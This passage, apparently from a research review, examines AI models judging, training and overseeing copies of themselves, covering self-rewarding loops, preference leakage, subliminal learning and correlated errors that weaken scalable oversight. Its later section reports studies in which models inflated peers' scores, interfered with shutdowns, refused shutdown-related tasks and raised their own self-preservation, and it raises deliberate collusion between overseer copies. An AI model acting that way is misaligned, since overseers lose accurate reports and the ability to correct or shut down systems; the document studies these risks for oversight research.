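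Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, write this kind of selection as a formula. If $P_t$ is the current prompt and $P_t^c$ the optimiser's proposed replacement, the next prompt is

$$P_{t+1} = \underset{P\,\in\,\{P_t,\;P_t^c\}}{\arg\max}\; f_B(P, D_{\text{val}})$$

where $f_B$ is the score of the task model $B$ on a set of validation questions $D_{\text{val}}$. The optimiser appears only as the source of $P_t^c$. The task model's own responses decide what stays.

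In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on a task about whether one statement follows from another. Three edits raised the score from 89.3 to 94.6. R1 then added a sensible-sounding instruction to separate factual assertions from opinions, but the score fell to 92.9, so the system discarded the edit. The fall may come from a single question, but the mechanism doesn't require the optimiser to identify why an edit failed.

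The chess results are also weak evidence that a model writes better prompts for its relatives. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the prompt changes for every model, and its relative Flash Lite gained the most, going from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved. But Flash Lite reached 32.4% and 33.2% with two methods that used no prompt-writing model and only added examples of puzzles already solved correctly during the search. With a method in which Gemini studied the failures and rewrote the instructions, it reached only 27.0%.

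Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly testing can make up for a lack of insight. Suppose half of the edits a model proposes for its copy are helpful, compared with a quarter of the edits it proposes for another model. After $n$ independent attempts, the chance of having found at least one helpful edit is

$$1 - 0.5^n \quad\text{for the copy and}\quad 1 - 0.75^n \quad\text{for the other model}$$

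Suppose each edit has a 50% chance of working if a copy proposes it and a 25% chance if another model does. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one edit works is 99.9% for the copy and 94.4% for the other model. Real edits aren't independent, and testing them costs money, so the copy would still save some effort. But the final scores would be hard to tell apart, which would fit the near-zero self-pairing effects that Lin and colleagues found.

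An outside optimiser can also get information directly from the task model. In HarnessCompass, a system described by Shah and Kathrotia, the task model reviews its own failed runs and reports where the tools or instructions held it back. A checker keeps only the reports that the record supports. These reports revealed clumsy tools that the results alone hadn't. If a model does have useful knowledge of itself, a developer can obtain it this way, whichever model writes the edits.

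The shared-prior hypothesis is therefore most plausible when nobody tests the prompt. For example, when Claude writes instructions for a subagent in Claude Code, it may get one attempt and see no record of earlier failures. In a fair test, several models would each write one prompt for every model in the group, including a copy of itself, without seeing any results. If writing for a copy gives an advantage, it should be largest on the first attempt and shrink as the writers get feedback.

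## What happens when a model is trained on a copy's verdicts?

If a model's verdicts decide what a copy of it learns, training changes the copy's weights, and even a small bias in the verdicts could affect everything the copy writes. By contrast, a developer can undo a bad prompt edit by restoring the old version.

### From verdict to reward

Anthropic was already training models on AI verdicts in 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues published *Constitutional AI*. In that paper, an assistant first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a short list of principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the better one in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model to predict how highly the judge would rate an answer.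 They used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers instead of using a separate preference model. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, out of five. They paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. The resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

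After two rounds of this, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with people about which of two answers was better 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. GPT-4 picked the winners, and the model's answers had more than doubled in length, which may have helped it win. But the researchers also preferred the later versions when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. No other model judged answers during training, so we don't know whether another model's verdicts would have worked better.

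### How a bonus compounds

Suppose a model writes two answers to a question. Answer A deserves 7 points out of ten and answer B deserves 6, but the judge always adds 2 points for B's style. The scores are 7 and 8, so training reinforces the worse answer. If the judge added half a point instead, the scores would be 7 and 6.5, and training would reinforce A.

To see what happens over several rounds, let $p_n$ be the probability that the model writes B rather than A after $n$ rounds. If each round maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model, then

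$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\,e^{(q_B+b-q_A)/\beta}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the scores the answers deserve, $b$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1.44$, each point of difference doubles the odds of the higher-scoring answer. The table shows how often the model would write the worse answer, B.

| Bonus for B | At the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
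|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.5 points | 50% | 41% | 26% | 15% |
| 2 points | 50% | 67% | 89% | 97% |

The effect accumulates even though the bonus stays the same. The bonus might also grow if the judge is retrained along with the model, as in the self-rewarding loop.

But a judge that adds the same bonus to everything its own model writes would do no harm here, since A would still score higher. Bias distorts this kind of training only if it favours some of the model's answers over others, such as those in its most typical style. A judge's general preference for its own model's answers matters when a developer mixes answers from several models, and Yang and colleagues found that judges can either favour or disfavour their own model's answers.

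### Ten rounds of refinement

Errors can build up even without training, as they did when Jin and colleagues fed medical verdicts back to the model for five rounds. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's rating of its own work changes in such a loop. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences, wrote texts containing required words, and solved maths problems. Each model criticised its answer, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score.

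The researchers defined bias as the model's score minus the true quality. Translation scores ran from -25 to 0, and a graduate student marked samples of 50 translations from Yoruba into English. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its translations after ten rounds by 14.6. Gemini's bias rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The translations hadn't measurably improved, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency.

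Bias also grew when a model chose from more candidates, as models do in a self-rewarding loop. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points and the one it chose from 32 by 20.9 points.

Much of this growth may come from selecting high-scoring translations rather than from self-preference. Suppose a judge is right on average but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it picks its favourite from 32 equally good translations, it will overrate that one by about 10 points, because its favourite is the one with the largest upward error. Keeping a revision only when its score rises has the same effect. Xu and colleagues didn't have other models judge the same translations, so their results can't separate self-preference from this selection effect.

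The bias fell and the translations improved when the feedback came from an evaluator called InstructScore. But InstructScore was given a correct translation, so this is better evidence for using a reference than for using a different judge. Size also helped, as the bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after about five rounds while the bias of the two smaller versions kept growing.

### Preference leakage

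Many developers train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the larger model favours its student when judging. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another on two public benchmarks.

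If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right), \qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

and $\bar W_j$ is the same average for the other student. For example, if each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. In an evenly matched case like this one, the score equals the self-pairing effect in percentage points.

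| Models that taught and judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | -0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in every pair that included Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Perhaps those two have similar preferences, so each rates the other's student about as highly as its own.

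Judges related to the teacher models also showed some of the bias. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. When the Mistral students wrote the training data for new students, the original judges still favoured the new students descended from their own by 19% to 22%.

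When asked to pick out their students, the judges did about as well as guessing, so they could hardly have recognised them. But a small classifier trained for this task identified the right student 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their teachers. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

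These students had learned by imitating a model's text. The score fell to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two answers and the researchers trained students on those choices with DPO. That figure is more relevant to training on verdicts. A choice between two answers reveals much less about a judge's style than a full answer does, although 30,000 choices can still reveal something. The bias disappeared (-2.7%) when the students saw a few of the larger models' answers in the prompt without being trained on them.

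### Subliminal learning

Rewriting can remove some of a teacher's style, but a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out everything except the numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists may name the cat as its favourite animal, though it never saw the teacher's prompt.

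*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that earlier research found that a student picks up its teacher's preference only if the two share a starting model, or at least have similar links between their outputs. One proposed explanation is that making certain numbers more likely in a model with given weights also makes certain words more likely. A model with different weights would link different words and numbers, so the same lists of numbers wouldn't teach it the same preference.

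Even with a shared starting model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists from a copy that favored wolves. At the best setting, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 12.9% when they tested the model without the system prompt used in training. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. It faded if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They found no effect for dolphins, or in Llama 3.1. Yet the share of wolf answers reached 98% when the system prompt identified Qwen as ChatGPT in both training and testing.

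*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that similar traits tend to transfer together, so a developer who filters for one trait may also miss others like it.

### The same student under different judges

In those experiments, the student copied the teacher's output. Kim and Choi tested whether a trait can also pass through a judge's scores alone, and whether the judge has to be the same model as the student. Their students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's starting model, with a preference for one animal added by a prompt or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text.

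The student wrote eight lists at a time. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the score $r_i$ of each list into an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Lists with a positive advantage become more likely. The researchers trained each student twice from the same starting point, once with a judge that preferred sloths, say, and once with a judge that preferred lemurs. Any difference between the two results, beyond chance, must then come from the judges' preferences.

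After 80 training steps, the student had clearly shifted towards its judge's animal in 17 of 46 experiments. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the shift disappeared. They then repeated all 46 experiments with a judge from the other model family, and none showed a clear shift. The same was true of all 16 tests with larger judges, some of them from the student's own family. Any one experiment could have missed a small effect, but across all 46 the effect was clearly larger when the judge was the student's own model.

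The other judges' scores also contained the preference, but it favoured different lists, and reinforcing those lists didn't move this student towards the animal. So the same-model effect is real here, and it depends on something more specific than a shared brand.

The effect was small, however. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%, and the animals that students actually named changed in only two experiments. With judges that preferred harsh or rude answers, the students' implied choices about how to describe themselves moved by at most about one percentage point. Some shifts went against the judge's preference.

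An ordinary copy has no added preference for sloths to pass on, so self-judging is more likely to strengthen what the model already does. Kim and Choi also found this effect. Their judge's scores almost exactly matched the student's own probabilities for the lists, so training pushed the student towards its most typical output, far more strongly than it passed on the animal preference. The style bonus in the earlier example also rewarded familiarity, but here familiarity was almost the entire reward.

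### More convincing errors

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested how self-judging affects accuracy, which lists of invented words can't show because they have no wrong answers. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained on the verdicts with DPO. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

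Other judges also accepted the new errors as correct. The table shows how often each judge accepted the student's wrong answers in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

Acceptance rose most in the model's own verdicts and least in Llama's. But Gemma accepted slightly more of the final errors than Qwen3-4B did, so choosing a judge from another family doesn't guarantee that fewer errors get through. A panel of judges from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the errors. Training against such a panel didn't solve the problem either.

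The possible damage depends on how often the model is wrong. With accuracy $a$, true acceptance rate $T$ and false acceptance rate $F$, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

$$\text{Gap} = (1-a)F - a(1-T) \le 1-a$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore reach a gap of 80 points, and this one reached 74. When the model could reason in writing, its accuracy started at 84%, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and it reached only 9. On factual questions, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge's scores didn't become inflated at all.

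Zhou also found that the model judged its own answers much better when it had to commit to a fresh solution before using the student's. It then accepted only 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt just asked it to recompute. Training on these stricter verdicts kept false acceptance at zero. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems that the student, answering without reasoning, had got wrong. It would probably help much less on questions like the medical ones, where a fresh attempt usually repeated the original error.

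Reasoning may protect other judges too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on the scores of small Qwen judges eventually earned very high rewards, but a stronger outside judge rated them worse. The decline was less severe when the training judge reasoned before scoring.

### Rewards that can be checked

When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key, using the same training method and data, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points. A wrong answer can't earn this reward by sounding convincing. But this kind of reward only guards against flaws that the check can detect, so a program can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain.

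A developer can apply the check first and have the model judge only the attempts that pass. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent compares pairs of its own attempts that have passed all the tests and picks the one that shows better working habits. Its choices agreed moderately well with those of an outside judge, Kimi K2.5, and somewhat less well later in training, but the agent's results kept improving. A biased choice here can reinforce clumsy working habits, but not a program that fails the tests.

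The check can also train the judge. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) rewards a model in mathematics when its verdict on its own answer matches that of a rule-based checker. After training, using the model's verdicts to pick one of eight answers raised accuracy by 2.0 to 8.6 points over the average answer. Because the judge had learned from the checker, this result doesn't show that an untrained copy would judge as well.

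Self-judging can still help when there is no answer key. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on medical and scientific questions, using a frozen copy of each starting model as the judge. The copy checked each answer against criteria written for that question, and the method gave more credit to the words that most influenced the copy's verdict. The models improved, and replacing the copy with larger Qwen or Llama judges made only a marginal difference. The specific criteria probably helped by leaving less room for the judge's own preferences, and freezing the judge kept its standards from changing as the student trained. However, a larger Qwen model gave the final scores, so some of the Qwen students' improvement could reflect a preference for answers from its own model family.

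## What do shared errors mean for the oversight of stronger models?

A judge that shares a model's errors can reward them in training and miss them once the model is in use. Missed errors threaten a common plan for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. In this plan, models that people already trust, often older or weaker ones, check a stronger model's work, and people look mainly at what the checkers flag. For example, a company might have an older model read each of the thousands of changes a new coding agent writes a day and send the suspicious ones to an engineer.

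The older model can be a worse programmer than the new one, but it has to notice some sign when the new one makes a mistake. If both accept the same faulty change, the engineer never sees it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what this depends on. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

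$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, 2.5% do. If the weaker model also accepts every false claim the better one accepts, 5% get past both, and the weaker model catches none of the better model's errors.

### A measure of similarity

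*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so their rate of agreement alone doesn't show this overlap. If their errors are independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two models that are each right half the time.

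Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), subtracts the agreement we'd expect from accuracy alone. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. For a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

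where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of question $x$. If every question has $m$ options, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct one, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. For example, two models that are always certain of their answers and are each right on 80% of four-option questions would give the same answer 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. A copy that always gave the same answers would score 1.

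### Judges and similar models

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with answer options and once without. The similarity scores came from the first set of answers, and the judges marked the second set without an answer key.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

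The researchers call this affinity bias, but it need not reflect any preference for similar models. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will pass a wrong answer that matches its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, produced a similar pattern without any judging of style. They used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the same company.

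It also made more accurate models look worse. The model supplying the key marks correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. A weaker overseer may therefore accept errors it shares with the stronger model and reject correct work that is beyond its own ability.

### Learning from a different model

Similarity also matters when a weaker model's labels train a stronger one (weak-to-strong training). Goel and colleagues tested this with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. They first fine-tuned each supervisor on correct answers, then trained the student on the supervisor's answers. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the gains they report.

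| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on the correct answers | 86.3% |
| Best possible if the student also learned everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The student came to outperform its supervisor, and it gained more on tasks where the two models had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in their accuracy.

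Such gains seem to come mostly from the supervisor's answers bringing out knowledge the student already has. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 71.9% of the time. But it was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the other student got wrong, so it probably learned something new from the supervisor as well. A copy of the student could still bring out the student's own knowledge, but it would have much less new knowledge to teach.

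The "weak" supervisors were more accurate than their students at the start because they had already been trained on the task. This makes the experiment less like supervising a superhuman model than its name suggests, because the developers of such a model may have no correct answers to train the supervisor on.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues worry most about their finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend appeared on both benchmarks and was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of it.

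Kim and colleagues found the same trend on two public leaderboards. On one, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Results from the two leaderboards differ on whether it helps to choose a model from another company. On the first, sharing a company raised the match rate by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. On the second, sharing a company raised it by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture by 7.6, and accuracy mattered less.

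Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared weakness. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and some answer keys contain errors. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which would make the errors look more alike even if the models had nothing else in common.

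Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, corrected for part of this. For 18 models from six families, they estimated how likely each was to fail a question of a given difficulty and how tempting each wrong option was, then counted only the overlap in errors beyond what these estimates predicted. Judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from models with which they shared more of this excess overlap. The correlation was about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and about 0.45 in mathematics. Errors in the answer keys could still contribute to the overlap, but shared errors seem to affect what judges accept.

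When the researchers combined several verifiers and gave less weight to those whose errors overlapped, accuracy rose by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote. They also gave more weight to the more accurate verifiers, so the gain may not be entirely due to independence.

### How much does another family help?

Gorbett and colleagues found reason to doubt that an overseer from a different model family is much safer. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but pairs from different families still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

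The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims will get past both models. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that figure to 8.2%. But if the new model is modestly less accurate and accepts 26% of false claims, the figure returns to 9.8%.

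An exact copy that always gave the same verdict would have a correlation of 1, so the pair would accept all 20% together. By this arithmetic, most of the benefit comes from using a different model, even a related one. Real copies do better than an exact copy would, because their outputs vary from run to run and they usually check an answer under a different prompt from the one that produced it. The experiment didn't include copies, and its models judged fixed claims rather than one another's work.

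Adding more outsiders has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 people, and the sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

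The best single judge matched the panel on that dataset (71.8%) and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In this case, a developer would have done better by picking the strongest judge than by assembling a varied panel.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17. That is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right. The best of these models can solve much harder problems, so for some of the 17 the answer key may be wrong or the automatic marker may have misread the answers.

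Forecasting questions are less likely to have a faulty answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from different questions.

### Strength against independence

A developer often has to choose between a strong overseer that shares the model's errors and a weaker one that doesn't. Suppose a copy catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share with the original and none of those it does, while a weaker outsider catches 70% of all errors. If $s$ is the fraction of errors that the copy shares, it catches $0.9(1-s)$ of the total. The outsider is better when

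$$0.9(1-s) < 0.7, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > 1-\frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.22$$

| Errors the copy shares | Copy catches | Outsider catches | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70% | 97% |
| 10% | 81% | 70% | 94% |
| 22% | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| 40% | 54% | 70% | 86% |
| 60% | 36% | 70% | 81% |

So the outsider is the better choice when the copy shares more than about 22% of the errors. This threshold falls to about 6% if the outsider catches 85% of errors and rises to 56% if it catches only 40%.

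The last column shows that two overseers can be much better than either alone. The calculation assumes that the outsider finds the copy's shared errors as easily as any others, and that the two overseers' remaining misses are independent. These assumptions are optimistic, because other models often miss the same errors that a copy misses. The table also leaves out false alarms, which become more common when either overseer can flag an answer.

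We don't know the value of $s$ for a frontier model, and it probably varies a lot by task. In the medical image study by Jin and colleagues, small models repeated their own wrong answer, or gave one compatible with it, 79% of the time. A copy that shared that many errors would catch only 19% of the errors in the example above, and almost any competent outsider would do better. But in the experiment on olympiad proofs by Pandit and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B caught only about 10% of the wrong steps. To do worse than Llama, the copy in the example would have to share at least 89% of the errors.

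A copy may catch some shared errors by running a program or answering a different question about the same image, even if it would repeat those errors when solving the problem again. If it caught 30% of the shared errors this way, $s$ would have to be above 33% for the outsider to do better than the copy.

### Should a copy be the overseer?

The main argument for using a copy as the overseer is that it can follow everything the original does. A weaker model may not understand a difficult proof or a large change to a program, and may then approve everything or reject correct work. Results on shared errors partly support the view that better understanding helps. Gorbett and colleagues looked for false claims that two models had both accepted, and a classifier trained only to recognise true claims was better at finding them than one trained on the shared errors themselves.

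But this argument supports using a strong overseer, which need not be a copy. If a rival's model is about as capable, the developer can use it to get an overseer that is both strong and somewhat independent. The argument for a copy is stronger when no such model exists, or when the developer can't send confidential work to another company. Even then, the developer could use an older model as a second overseer.

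A copy might also recognize the original's habits, such as the shortcuts it tends to take. But the evidence that models can predict their own failures is weak, and a different model can learn to recognize many of the same habits from records of past mistakes.

The most serious objection to using a copy is that its failures are systematic. If the original has a false belief about how a library function works, every copy starts with the same belief, so ten copies may all approve the same bug. In Kohli's formula, ten judges with a correlation of 1 count as a single vote. Other models share many errors too, and a copy often catches mistakes caused by chance or a crowded context. These points show that a copy is useful, but not that it is as good as another model of equal strength.

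The counterarguments to the claim that models are lenient toward their own work have mixed support. Moving an action to a new conversation removes much of a model's self-attribution bias, but the model still tends to accept its own errors there. A different model also does not always catch the errors that a copy misses. In the code review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's failed programs than Claude did.

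In all these cases, the overseer tries to report problems but fails. An overseer could also deliberately cooperate with its copy by choosing not to report a problem it recognises. Good results at catching ordinary mistakes wouldn't rule this out.

### Do models protect other models?

Some evidence suggests that models will misreport another model's performance to protect it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks such as grading another AI agent or managing the server that held its weights. If the model did the task properly, the other agent would be shut down. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown, and it learned only that the agent existed and how well the two had worked together.

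All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, for instance by raising its score or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often, in up to 99% of trials, when the agent had been cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that it refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

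*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the main tests on five of the models. The effect of past cooperation went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size was less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. Across four models, people got about as much protection as AI agents did, so the behaviour doesn't look like loyalty to other AIs. It could come from a general reluctance to cause harm, which safety training may encourage, or from role-playing a story about colleagues. Inflated scores are a problem for oversight whatever the cause, but these explanations give less reason to expect a model to favour a copy of itself.

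The presence of another agent can also make a model more likely to protect itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models decide about a shutdown with and without a peer in the scenario. When a peer was present, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%.

None of these results shows whether models protect copies more than other models. Potter and colleagues emphasise comparisons between cooperative and uncooperative peers. The replication compared AI agents with people, and Yang compared a model's decisions about itself with its decisions about a peer. To test this, researchers would have to keep the agent's record the same and change only whether it was a copy of the overseer. They would also have to vary separately what the overseer was told about the agent's identity, since a label alone can change how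 models treat one another.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents that had to agree on a decision. When the agents could see one another's model family, they split into factions by family, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them, and disappeared without them, so shared weights clearly weren't the cause.

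Labels can also affect which errors a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 16.4% when they were labelled as the model's own family, and 6.9% when they were labelled as another family. The increase for the model's own family could be due to chance. The effect of family mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents favoured their group mainly when they had watched it favour itself, which suggests that such favouritism isn't attachment to the group.

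The closest evidence on copies comes from Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They told five open models that an identical deployment with the same weights, context and goals was running elsewhere, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. The models agreed to be shut down and replaced by the copy 47% of the time, and by an unrelated model 58% of the time, so they didn't prefer the copy as a successor.

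This changed after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights and expressed no wishes or values. The models then recognised the copy as themselves in 70% of answers. They accepted it as a replacement 74% of the time, compared with 18% for an unrelated model. How a model treats its copies may therefore depend on what its developer has taught it about itself. However, these scenarios concerned the model's own replacement and didn't test whether it would grade a copy more gently or hide a copy's mistakes.

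## How can a developer choose and test a pairing?

The easiest remedy is to have the copy check the work in a fresh context. This removes much of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated actions that appeared in their own turn. It takes some extra compute, because the new run has to process the work and its background again. A copy can still repeat its mistakes in a fresh context, as Jin and colleagues found when they tested medical verifiers.

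### Hiding the author

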